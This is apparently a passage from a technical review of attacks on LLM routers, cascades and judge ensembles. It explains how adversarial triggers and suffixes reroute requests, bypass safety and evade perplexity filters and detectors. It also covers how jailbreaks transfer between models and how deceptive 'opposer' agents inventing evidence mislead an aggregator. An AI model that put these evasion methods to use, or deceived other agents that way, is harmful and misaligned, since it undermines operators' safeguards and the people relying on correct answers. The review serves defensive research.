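The table shows results for attackers who can read the scores. The first three columns of figures give the *rerouting success rate*, the share of requests that switched to the model the attacker intended, out of those that would otherwise have gone to the other one. The last column gives the share of all harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

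| Router | Raise cost (mathematics) | Lower quality (mathematics) | Bypass safety (harmful prompts) | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| LLM | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

**Cost.** Attacks meant to raise cost worked on every router. The attack sent at least 92.9% of mathematics problems to GPT-4o, up from 50%, and the answers improved accordingly. The least successful attempt to raise cost on these problems used the readable trigger against the LLM router and had a success rate of 41%. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues give an average success rate of more than 80% for rerouting attacks. That figure can only describe attacks on cost, because most of their rates for the other two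 goals are far lower.

To find out why the upward attacks work, one experiment compared the LLM router's internal representations of about 2,300 easy and difficult questions, with and without triggers. Easy questions with a trigger were closer to ordinary difficult questions than to ordinary easy ones. The router appears to treat the trigger as a sign of complexity.

Attacks meant to worsen answers worked best on mathematics problems. On exam and open-ended questions, most success rates stayed below 60%. On the matrix-factorisation router, the share of correct answers to mathematics problems fell from 38% to 15.1%, almost as low as Mixtral's own 14%. On the LLM router, the share rose slightly, from 33% to 33.8%.

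Zhang and colleagues tested 50 harmful questions, each in its plain form and with each of four existing jailbreaks, for a total of 250 prompts. They had a separate classifier judge whether the answers were harmful, because rerouting a prompt to the weak model does not guarantee a harmful answer. Half of the prompts were already going to Mixtral, the weak model, before the attack. A rerouting success rate of 92.4% on the matrix-factorisation router therefore raised the share of harmful answers by only 30.6 percentage points, and a rate of 23.4% on the BERT router raised it by about 7.

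The rerouting success rate can also mislead because it doesn't count requests that move in the direction the attacker didn't want. On the LLM router, where the attack backfired overall, an 8.7% success rate means that about 11 of the 125 prompts that would have gone to GPT-4o moved to Mixtral, while about 16 moved from Mixtral to GPT-4o. Readable triggers worked better on this router, raising harmful answers from 40.4% to 50.8%. An attacker who could choose the best method for each router would therefore have gained on all four, but only by 7 to 14 percentage points on three of them.

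Jailbreaks and rerouting triggers can interfere with each other. Plain harmful questions and short, readable jailbreaks were the easiest to reroute. Jailbreaks that wrap the question in a long template or add gibberish were harder to reroute, and on the BERT and similarity routers, the trigger almost never rerouted a jailbreak that builds a nested fictional scenario. The trigger presumably affects the score less when it makes up less of the text. An attacker who needs a jailbreak even for the weak model would have to find one that leaves the trigger working.

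In all of these experiments, the harmful prompts start out evenly split between the strong and weak models, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at those prompts' median score. With a threshold based on ordinary traffic, the weak model may already receive most of the harmful prompts, leaving fewer to move to it.

Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, studied three routers trained on human preferences and two commercial ones. A BERT-based router sent all coding and mathematics questions to the strongest model, even the simple ones, and sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models. In a 2025 version of the study, which used GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, most prompts from a standard collection of harmful requests went to Mistral, which made attacks more likely to succeed. Nobody had manipulated the routers. A short harmful question often looks easy,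 so a router that estimates difficulty will tend to send it to the cheap model. For safety, this default may matter more than the attacks. It could also explain cases that look like deliberate rerouting, possibly including the disputed report about GPT-5's router that Zhang and colleagues cite as a real example.

### Filters and detectors

The most obvious defence is to look for gibberish. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and an operator can calculate it with little compute using an old model such as GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues found that a simple perplexity cut-off caught 97% of the mathematics problems with one of their prefixes and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones.

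They then changed the search to favour prefixes with a normal perplexity as well as a high router score. With the same cut-off, the filter caught none of the problems carrying the new prefix. The attack's average success rate across the four routers and three types of question fell only slightly, from 94% to 81%.

Zhang and colleagues found two further weaknesses in perplexity filtering. Readable triggers have almost normal perplexity, and the filter caught none of them. A single cut-off also works poorly for mixed traffic. They set theirs at about 224, just high enough to let through every normal question in their data. Open-ended questions with a gibberish prefix had an average perplexity of about 330, so the filter caught many of them. Exam questions with the same kind of prefix averaged 74, well above the normal 26.5 but far below the cut-off, and all got through.

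Existing safety filters did no better. Meta's Prompt Guard, which looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections, caught most of the triggers but also flagged nearly all normal questions. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, performed at about chance level, which makes sense because a school mathematics problem with a rerouting trigger contains nothing harmful. When the four routers voted on each request, the attacks still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, because a trigger that works on one of these routers usually works on the others.

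Shafran and colleagues suggest that an operator who detects a trigger either reject the request or send it to the weak model. Sending it to the weak model protects the budget, but it would help an attacker who wants that model because it refuses less. The attacker could reach it just by making a request look suspicious.

Other defences that Shafran and colleagues discuss have practical problems. An operator could have a language model judge whether each request looks natural, or paraphrase it to remove the trigger, but an extra call to a capable model can cost as much as routing saves. The operator could also watch for users whose requests go to the strong model unusually often, and raise the threshold for sending their requests there. Better-disguised triggers won't defeat this defence, because it doesn't rely on recognising them. However, it penalises people who simply ask hard questions,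 and an attacker can open new accounts.

Zhang and colleagues built a dedicated detector, RerouteGuard. It uses a small language model that reads two requests and predicts whether they are of the same kind, either both normal or both manipulated. The detector compares each new request with four requests known to be normal. If the model predicts "different" in at least three of the comparisons, the detector blocks the request before it reaches the router. The comparison was important because the same kind of model, when trained to judge requests one at a time, flagged more than 85% of normal exam and mathematics questions, although it did well on open-ended questions like those in its training data.

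In the paper's tests, RerouteGuard caught nearly 100% of the triggers and took 0.009 seconds per request, less than any of the four routers. The paper puts its average false alarm rate below 2.5% in one part and below 4% in another. On a separate set of 11,421 difficult but innocent questions, it wrongly flagged about 4%.

At those false-alarm rates, most blocked requests would be innocent if attacks were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests carry a trigger and the detector catches them all. At a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it would also block about 248 innocent requests, or 71% of all those blocked. At 4%, it would block 396 innocent requests, or 80% of the total blocked. An operator could send flagged requests to a default model instead of blocking them, provided that attackers gain nothing by reaching that model.

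The near-perfect detection rate was also measured on familiar types of attack. The test triggers were new, but they came from the same three methods as the training triggers. Zhang and colleagues did test attackers who adapt to the detector. An attacker who could read both the router's and the detector's scores never succeeded. One with access to the detector's gradients succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases, depending on the router, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector.

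This is a large reduction, but a success rate of around 30% may be enough for an attacker who can try again with another trigger. These attackers also used universal triggers, and triggers tailored to each request might get past the detector more often. In the earlier experiments by Shafran and colleagues, when the attacker could see the router, tailored prefixes moved 96% to 100% of requests up to the stronger model, more than universal prefixes did.

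All the published detection rates are for triggers that send ordinary questions to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on easy questions to catch these triggers, and did not test it on the harmful prompts they had rerouted to Mixtral. It is still unknown how well the detector works against attackers who want the weak model, and it can't help with harmful requests that the router sends to the weak model without a trigger.

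## Experiments that attack cascades

Unlike a router, a cascade decides whether to stop only after the cheapest model has answered, so an attacker can target the answer, the decision to stop, or both. In tests where the attacker could see every component, attacks on both spoiled most of the answers or eliminated most of the savings. The damage was much smaller on cascades built from commercial models.

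### The stopping rule

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) described the design that most later cascades follow. In the peer-reviewed version, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) divide this design into an order of models, a scorer and a stopping rule. They call the first part a "router", but the order is the same for every request.

The scorer is DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters, which Chen and colleagues trained on past answers labelled right or wrong. For a request q and the answer aᵢ from model i, it produces a score gᵢ(q, aᵢ) between 0 and 1. The cascade compares the score with a threshold τᵢ for that model:

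- if gᵢ(q, aᵢ) > τᵢ, the cascade returns the answer and stops;
- otherwise it *escalates*, meaning that it passes the request to the next model.

If a request reaches the last model, the user receives that model's answer. The scorer and the thresholds make up the decision module.

In one test, the cascade read news headlines and predicted what they implied for the price of gold. It called GPT-J first, then J1-L, then GPT-4, with thresholds of 0.96 and 0.37. 33.7% of headlines went on to J1-L, and 16.6% reached GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could be more accurate because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of the headlines. Across five datasets, Chen and colleagues matched the best single model's accuracy at 52% to 98% lower cost.

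A cascade depends on a small model that can accurately score the answers of much larger ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced their scoring model, DistilBERT, with ALBERT, which has 11 million parameters, the cascade performed worse.

### Why fooling one part may not be enough

An attacker who tries to make a cascade give a wrong answer by fooling only the cheap model may fail, because the decision module may give the answer a low score and pass the request to a stronger model, which corrects the mistake. If the attacker fools only the decision module, it accepts the cheap model's answer, which is often right.

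In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li attack both the smaller models in a cascade and its decision modules. The attacker can change only the text of the request. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows how the cascade works and can read the weights of the smaller models and decision modules. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only answers, response times and costs, or builds the attack on a substitute system. The attacker may want wrong answers, harmful answers or a higher bill. Enough needless escalation could also slow the service for everyone else.

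The attack adds a short suffix of odd tokens to the request and builds it in alternating steps. The first step finds tokens that make the cheap model answer wrongly, and the second finds tokens that push the decision module towards the attacker's preferred choice. The cheap model also receives the second step's tokens, which can return it to the right answer. The search therefore tries first for tokens that leave the cheap model's answer unchanged, then for tokens that at least keep a wrong answer wrong. It drops this condition only if it finds neither.

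A setting p controls what the attack does with answers it has already spoiled. At p = 0, it tries to make the cascade accept all of them, which lowers accuracy. At p = 1, it tries to make the cascade escalate every request, which raises cost.

The table shows results on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The cheap model was Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the decision module used DistilBERT, and the strong model was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. Cost is an index that weights tokens by typical prices and by model size.

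| Suffix | Correct answers | Requests escalated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 42% | 102 |
| Random tokens | 68.5% | 77.5% | 215 |
| Aimed at the cheap model only | 70% | 87% | 243 |
| Aimed at the decision module only | 53.5% | 60.5% | 168 |
| Aimed at both, p = 0 | 16% | 26% | 61 |
| Aimed at both, p = 1 | 66% | 91% | 255 |
| None, strong model alone | 86.5% | – | 277 |

When the attack targeted only the cheap model, the cascade escalated 87% of requests, and the strong model answered many of them correctly. Only the joint attack reduced accuracy to 16%. It also cut costs by 40%, because most requests stopped at the cheap model, so an operator who monitored only costs would think the system had improved.

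### One request that stops too early and one that should have stopped

In Sun and colleagues' first example from the gold-headline task, GPT-2 is the cheap model, Phi-3 is the strong one, and the headline begins "June gold soars after jobs report". Without a suffix, GPT-2 correctly answers "up" and the decision module stops there. With the suffix, GPT-2 answers "neutral" and the module still stops, so the headline never reaches Phi-3 and the user gets a wrong answer. Phi-3 might well have answered correctly, since on headlines with these suffixes it was correct 63% of the time on its own, compared with 21% for the cascade.

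The second example is about gold prices being lower in Asia while Chinese markets are shut. GPT-2 correctly answers "down" with or without the suffix. The suffix changes only the decision module's choice, from stopping to escalating, so the operator pays to run Phi-3 on a question that GPT-2 had already answered correctly.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per request, the strong one costs 25, and the cascade normally escalates 40% of requests. The average cost per request is 1 + 0.40 × 25 = 11. If an attacker makes the cascade escalate every request, the average rises to 1 + 25 = 26, about 2.4 times as much. That is slightly more than the 25 the operator would have paid using the strong model alone, because the operator now pays for both models on every request.

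### How large the effects are

The paper's introduction gives figures only for the largest effects, and nearly all are relative changes. The medians below come from the white-box results for two-model cascades, which cover nine tests of accuracy and ten of cost and time.

| Reported maximum | Values behind it | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy down 84.6% | 81% → 12.5%, or 68.5 percentage points | Down 71%, or 55 points |
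| Token cost up 148.9% | 102 → 255 | Up 53% |
| Running time up 108.9% | 2.02 → 4.22 seconds | Up 38% |
| Jailbreak success up 81.4% | 3% → 82%, or 79 percentage points | Only one such test |

The jailbreak figure of 81.4% is mislabelled. It is the relative fall in the share of harmful requests that the cascade blocked, which dropped from 97% to 18%. The jailbreak success rate rose by 79 percentage points, or about 27-fold. On a three-model cascade, it rose from 2% to 69% when the attack targeted the first stage and from 2% to 42% when it targeted the second.

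In that two-model jailbreak test, 77.5% of requests stopped at the 3-billion-parameter model. A separate model judged whether the answers were unsafe, but nobody measured whether they would have been useful to a criminal. Escalation to the strong model offered some protection. When the attack aimed to raise costs instead, 91.5% of the harmful requests reached the strong model, and only 13.5% of all requests produced unsafe answers.

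The optimised suffix matters much less for cost than for accuracy. Depending on the dataset, random tokens alone produced about 30% to 90% of the cost increase that the p = 1 attack achieved. The search for an optimised suffix can take 300 steps with 512 candidates at each, and the published examples use a different suffix for every headline, so someone who only wants to waste an operator's money might do better to send a lot of random text. At p = 1 the attack removed most of the saving, but even then no cascade in these tests cost more than using its strong model alone on clean requests.

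The attack at p = 1 is also a poor way for a user to get better answers cheaply, because the strong model also receives the suffix. On SQuAD 2.0, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% even though 91% of requests went to the strong model.

*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for questions about images. Its cascades calculate a confidence score from the cheap model's own output, without a separate scorer, and escalate if the score falls below a threshold γ. The attacker can see the cheap model's probabilities, or those of a related model, but doesn't know how the cascade calculates confidence or what γ is.

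The attack shrinks the picture slightly and adds a patterned border 16 pixels wide. To design the border, Liu and colleagues record the probability that the cheap model assigns to each possible next token when given the clean image. They flatten these probabilities without changing their order, then adjust the border until the model's output is close to the flattened version. This lowers the model's confidence, but it still favours the same answer. The middle of the picture stays intact for the strong model to read, and the same border works on many images.

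On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images, the border cut the average probability a small Gemma model assigned to its chosen answer from 0.87 to 0.04. A confidence measure based on every token of the reply fell from 0.86 to 0.49, and one based on agreement between repeated answers fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Switching between these measures would therefore probably not protect an operator from the attack.

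### Whether the weakness is inherent

Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary cascades are inherently more vulnerable than their strongest model. They split the cascade's errors according to where it stopped. The requests that reach the last model cancel out, because the strong model answers them in both systems. What remains is

cascade's error rate − strong model's error rate = Σᵢ P(stop at i) × (error rate of model i − error rate of the strong model),

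where the sum covers the earlier models, and both error rates on the right apply only to the requests that stopped at model i.

A cascade makes more errors than its strong model alone, even without an attacker, if the strong model is at least as accurate as each earlier model on the requests that stop at that model, and more accurate on at least one of these groups. An attack can widen this gap by making more requests stop early or by making the earlier models less accurate on those that do.

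The algebra is correct, but the assumption is a strong one. Suppose a cascade stops at the cheap model for 70% of requests, and on those requests the cheap model errs 4% of the time and the strong model 6%. The cascade then makes fewer errors overall than the strong model alone, by 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points. The strong model can still be far better on average, because the decision module selects the requests that the cheap model handles well. FrugalGPT got its accuracy gains this way, and in the paper on attacks, the unattacked cascade scored 78% on the gold headlines while its strong model scored 76%.

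The scores of 21% and 63% on the same task make the assumption much more plausible under attack. However, the comparison favours the strong model, because the researchers designed the suffixes to fool the cascade's early parts. An attacker who faced only the strong model would design a suffix for that model, and the paper's results tables don't include that test. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a cascade is weaker than its strong model whenever an attacker can get bad answers past the decision module.

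### What carries over to systems the attacker cannot see

The study covers nine datasets and 33 cascades, 23 with two models and ten with three. It reports 12 model architectures, which matches the number of open models it lists, and it also used nine models through paid services. The detailed white-box results come from only three cascades. Sun and colleagues tested the other 30 with suffixes they had built on one of two open cascades, apparently always for the gold-headline task.

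Accuracy fell by 29.5 to 45 percentage points in cascades of open models when at least two of the three components differed from the original. It fell by 15.5 to 23 points in cascades of commercial models. In a commercial cascade where Grok 3 mini answered first and Claude Opus 4.5 was the strong model, the suffixes cut the cascade's accuracy from 94% to 74.5%, while Opus alone fell from 94% to 88%. A stronger final model did not protect the cascade much, because it never received many of the questions that the first model got wrong.

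Sun and colleagues say that these transferred attacks also raised costs on commercial models, but their tables show that costs fell in every such test, by 10% to 45%. A drop is to be expected, since they built the suffixes to make cascades stop early. They did not test whether a transferred attack designed to raise costs would do so on a commercial cascade.

Sun and colleagues also found that three-model cascades can suffer more than two-model ones, and concluded that extra stages add weaknesses. Their largest transferred effect, a fall from 76.5% to 13%, came from a three-model cascade. But a two-model cascade of Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 lost 27 points under attack, and only 20 points under the same suffixes after they added Mistral 7B in the middle. The quality of the extra model and its decision module probably matters more than the number of stages.

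These tests also differ from an attack on a real service because the researchers set up the decision modules themselves, even when the answering models were commercial. The modules were small open models of the same kinds as those they had attacked, and a company's own module might behave quite differently. The paper names two commercial products, CascadeFlow and Microsoft's router, as examples of the design. CascadeFlow checks a cheap model's output before escalating, but Microsoft's router chooses a model before any has answered, so it has no stopping decision of this kind to attack.

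Sun and colleagues also tried a gradient-free search that sends queries and observes the responses, including some information about routing. It was slightly weaker than the white-box attack on three datasets. An attacker who can tell from the response time whether a request escalated has part of that routing information.

### Defences, and a check on the final answer

The first defence adds random noise to the cascade's internal representation of the suffix. On the gold headlines, it raised accuracy under the p = 0 attack from 23% to only 29%. The test favoured the defender, who would not normally know which words belong to the suffix.

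The other defences look for strange text and cut words off the end of a suspicious request. The last two columns give each filter's results at its strictest setting.

| Filter looks for | Accuracy under attack (23% with no filter) | Attacks stopped | Ordinary requests wrongly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a language model finds surprising | 42% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| Unusual characters | 50% | 25.5% | 6.5% |
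| Too few characters per token | 41.5% | 79% | 45.5% |

None of the filters came close to restoring the original accuracy of 78%. The filter for unusual characters restored the most accuracy even though it stopped the fewest attacks, a contradiction that the paper does not explain. The tests also leave out attackers who adapt to the filters, and such attackers defeated a similar filter on routers.

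In one case, changing the decision module helped more than any of these filters. Suffixes built against a cascade with BERT as its decision module cut its accuracy to 21%. With ALBERT instead, accuracy under the same suffixes was 52%, though normal accuracy fell from 78% to 75%. ALBERT was the weakest scorer in the FrugalGPT tests, so the change probably helped because the attacker had not built the suffixes against it. An attacker who learned of the change could build new ones. The cascade also escalated more of the attacked requests, which raised its cost by 59%.

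An independent check on the final answer would help most against harmful answers. A check that stopped 90% of them would cut the 82% jailbreak rate to about 8%. It should preferably read the answer without the request, so that the attacker's suffix can't influence it directly.

Wrong answers are harder to catch, because checking for correctness is the same job the decision module does. The same suffix may also work on a small model used as the checker, and using a strong model would cost about as much as sending it every request in the first place. Some tasks are easier to check. In one of the nine datasets, for example, the model must write a sentence that contains certain words, which a few lines of code can verify.

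A final check does not reduce the cost, because the operator has already paid for the strong model by the time the check runs. Retrying after each failed check adds to the bill. Sun and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal escalation. As with routers, keeping a suspicious user's requests on the cheap model would protect the budget but could help someone who wants harmful answers.

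## Ensembles and votes: when several models fail together

An operator can have several models judge the same request or answer and combine their verdicts. This works well against attacks that fool only some of the models. But models share many of their mistakes, and an attacker can look for inputs that fool all of them. In some ensembles, a final model also reads what the others wrote, so a single deceptive model can do far more damage than it could with just a vote.

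### What a vote gains

Suppose three judges check every request. An attack gets past each of them 10% of the time, and each wrongly flags 2% of innocent requests. The table compares three rules for combining their verdicts, and its last column assumes that false alarms are independent.

| The system blocks a request if | Attacks that get through, if misses are independent | Attacks that get through, if all judges miss the same ones | Innocent requests blocked |
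|---|---|---|---|
| any judge flags it | 0.1% | 10% | 5.9% |
| at least two judges flag it | 2.8% | 10% | 0.1% |
| all three judges flag it | 27.1% | 10% | 0.0008% |

If three judges each miss 10% of attacks, and their errors are independent, an attack gets past a majority vote 2.8% of the time. This is the chance that it fools exactly two judges plus the chance that it fools all three, or 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³. If each judge also raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless inputs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If the judges all miss the same attacks, three judges catch no more attacks than one under any voting rule.

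The choice of rule also affects how easily a saboteur can make the system turn away legitimate users. If the saboteur could trigger a false alarm from each of three judges 10% of the time, independently, the system would block 27.1% of the targeted requests if any judge can block, and 2.8% under a majority vote.

Real judges fall between full independence and full overlap. Suppose 5% of attacks fool all three judges, and each judge independently misses enough of the rest to bring its total to 10%. A majority vote then lets 5.8% of attacks through, about twice as many as with independent judges. If any judge can block, 5.0% get through, which is fifty times as many as with independent judges. Letting any judge block appears safest in theory, but it therefore depends most on the judges being independent.

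### How independent the judges are

The case for large panels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent voters, and that no way of weighting their votes could recover the rest.

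Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found something similar in a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the judges always err together. They estimated that the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the usual formula for n equally correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies, so using judges from several companies does not make them independent.

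An operator also can't choose a voting rule from an average correlation. Here are two ways 100 attacks might fare against three judges.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Fool all three judges | 3 | 0 |
| Fool exactly two | 0 | 9 (3 for each pair) |
| Fool exactly one | 21 (7 for each judge) | 12 (4 for each judge) |
| Fool none | 76 | 79 |
| **Get past a majority vote** | **3** | **9** |
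| **Get through if any judge can block** | **3** | **0** |

In both patterns, each judge misses 10 attacks, each pair of judges shares 3 misses, and the correlation between any two judges is 0.22, close to the average that Hossain and colleagues measured. Yet a majority vote lets through three times as many attacks in pattern B as in pattern A. Giving every judge a veto stops all of those attacks in pattern B but makes no difference in pattern A.

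Hossain and colleagues also found that which voting method works better depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose the voting method before applying it to new data. An operator who wants the panel to stop attacks would need to include attacks among those examples, because judges that make different mistakes on ordinary material may still fail on the same attack.

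### The ceiling on choosing among answers

The *joint failure rate* is the share of inputs on which every model in a pool fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) calls this rate β and shows that it limits many kinds of multi-model system. Routers, cascades and votes all return an answer that one of the models gave, so they cannot be right when every model is wrong. Their accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − β, and they can improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β.

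If any judge on a panel can block, an attack gets through exactly when every judge misses it. The attack success rate is therefore the fraction of attacks that all the judges miss.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, using the 330 problems that had results for every model. The best model solved 83.6% of them. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have solved 94.8%.

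Researchers usually report the average correlation between pairs of models instead of β. Chen proves that pairwise figures cannot determine β for three or more models, and patterns A and B above are an example. To test how much this matters in practice, Chen predicted β from the correlations. A statistical model in which one hidden factor links all the models' errors predicted joint failures on 2.1% of the problems, and a fuller version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. Both predictions were less than half the observed rate.

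The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and its lower end is only just above both predictions. An error in the answer key would also look like a joint failure, so even a few such errors among the 17 would noticeably inflate the rate. The gap also depends on the method of prediction. An earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable kind of correlation and found a 32-fold gap, which Chen now calls spurious.

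The gap also depends on pool size. When Chen drew smaller groups of models at random, the predictions were exact for pairs, and the gap grew steadily to about 2.5-fold for all 67 models. Pairwise correlations should therefore be much less misleading for an operator with three judges than they were here, although the two patterns show that they can still mislead.

Joint failures were common on other open-ended tasks. Every model failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and all 18 models in another test failed on 5 of 63 programming problems. But 52 models had no joint failures on 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same 10. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss would be below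 one in a million. Guessing could also make a large panel of models that answer yes or no look diverse, even when none of them can recognise a particular attack.

The ceiling describes a perfect selector, and ordinary votes did much worse. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was less accurate by 10 percentage points on hard exam questions and by 2 points on an easier mix, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three answers from the best one.

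Nobody designed these questions to fool the models, so the joint failure rate of 5.2% doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed. Attacks could succeed much more often, because an attacker can try many inputs and keep the ones that work on every model in the ensemble.

### When an attacker looks for shared failures

An *adversarial example* is an input with small changes that cause a neural network to misclassify it. Before chatbots built on large language models existed, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences against such inputs could add up to a strong one. It studied two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other and a third that combined three independent methods. An attacker who adapted to each combination defeated all three with only small changes to the input. More recently, a vote among the four routers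 that Zhang and colleagues attacked offered almost no protection.

Attackers don't always have to test an input on every member, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes jailbreaks transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and ran each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A prompt's *strength* on a model was the average score its answers received for being harmful and helpful. The prompt counted as a success on another model if the best of its ten answers there scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

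Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another when it was strong against the original model and when the two models represented harmless text similarly. They measured this similarity by checking whether both models place the same prompts close together. Jailbreaks transferred well between all highly similar models, but also between some dissimilar ones. Building an ensemble from dissimilar models may therefore reduce the risk that one jailbreak works on several of them, but not remove it.

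An attacker can also make one model more similar to another. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the original. Because the training used only harmless requests, an operator who looks only for harmful traffic might not notice someone preparing such a copy.

Attack transfer rates vary widely. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, the most transferable attack succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports success rates of 90% and 91% in the two directions between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1 on one set of questions, but only 40% from Qwen2.5-Max to OpenAI's o4-mini. An attacker can also reuse a model that writes attacks, rather than the attack text itself. In *Climbing the Hill*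 (2026), a language model trained to write prompt injections against one target also wrote successful ones against targets that were not part of its training.

How often an attack transfers also depends on which model it first worked against. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models succeeded on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones.

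Adding a weaker judge to a strong one therefore helps less than their separate miss rates suggest. If the strong judge misses 0.5% of attacks and the weak one misses 8.5%, about 0.04% of attacks would get past both if the misses were independent. But if 44% to 81% of the attacks that beat the strong judge also beat the weak one, 0.22% to 0.41% get past both, roughly five to ten times as many. This is a rough estimate, because the competition tested agents, not judges, but it suggests that an attacker facing such a panel should try to beat the strongest judge first.

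### Counting votes and reading arguments

An attacker may control a member of the ensemble and not just its input, for example by supplying a model to a system that uses models from several companies, or by planting instructions in something only that member reads. The damage then depends on how the *aggregator* combines the members' outputs.

A program that counts votes receives one label from each member. A dishonest member can cast a wrong vote, but it is outvoted if two honest members vote correctly. An aggregator that reads text is more exposed, because a dishonest member can invent evidence, dispute the other members' reasoning, claim to be certain, or give the aggregator instructions. The aggregator can also write an answer that no member gave, so Chen's ceiling doesn't apply to it. It may find the right answer when every member was wrong, but it can also give a wrong answer when most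 or all of them were right.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a mixture-of-agents with seven members on 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Three models wrote first, three others read those texts and wrote their own, and a seventh gave the final answer. The final model couldn't see the passage and relied on the three texts before it. The honest members knew the correct answer and argued for it. A "promoter" was told that a wrong answer was correct. An "opposer" also argued against the correct answer and was free to make things up.

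The table shows the share of correct final answers for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 as the final model.

| Final model's parameters | All members honest | One promoter | One opposer | Three opposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 23.0% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% | 43.0% |

With one opposer, the final model received three texts, two of them from members that had the right answer. A majority vote of those three would have been right almost every time, so nearly all of the loss comes from how the final model handled the arguments. A single mistaken member did little harm to the larger models, while a deliberately deceptive one did several times as much. With three opposers, the final model still received two honest texts and one dishonest one, but two opposers had written in the first round, and their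 false arguments apparently weakened the honest texts that followed.

The paper highlights a more extreme result. When each member saw only part of the passage and Mixtral 8x22B gave the final answer, one opposer cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Mixtral alone, without the passage or any advice, got 37.9%. This was the worst case Wolf and colleagues found, and the tests with full passages are a better guide to the typical damage from one opposer. Lying was also unusually effective in this set-up because the aggregator couldn't read the passage to check the claims.

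On open-ended questions, an automated judge compared the system's answers with GPT-4's. After an adjustment for answer length, Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of the comparisons alone and 49.2% as the final model of a mixture-of-agents. With one dishonest 405-billion-parameter member, the mixture's win rate fell to 37.9%, erasing the gain. In this test, a dishonest member lowered the win rate about as much with a larger final model as with a smaller one. The dishonest member's own ability mattered more. Replacing an honest member with a dishonest version of itself lowered the win rate by 11.3 points for the 405-billion-parameter model and 7.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

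Voting also loses some of its advantage if the members read one another's judgments before they vote. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) covers panels that judge images and text together, and finds that forged verdicts attributed to other members mislead honest members, changing their votes before the count.

### When the aggregator cannot check the evidence

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested aggregators that depend on one report. They wrote short fictional stories, each followed by a question with two possible answers. An attacking model persuaded a "worker" model to choose the wrong answer, and the worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator that saw neither the story nor the attack. Five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When the aggregators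 also received the original story, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were wrong as often as before.

The 751 cases are less alarming than they look, because the facts were fictional and the aggregator had only the report, so it had almost no way to detect the error. The 780 trials without an error are more informative, because the same misleading reports did no harm when the aggregator could check them against the source.

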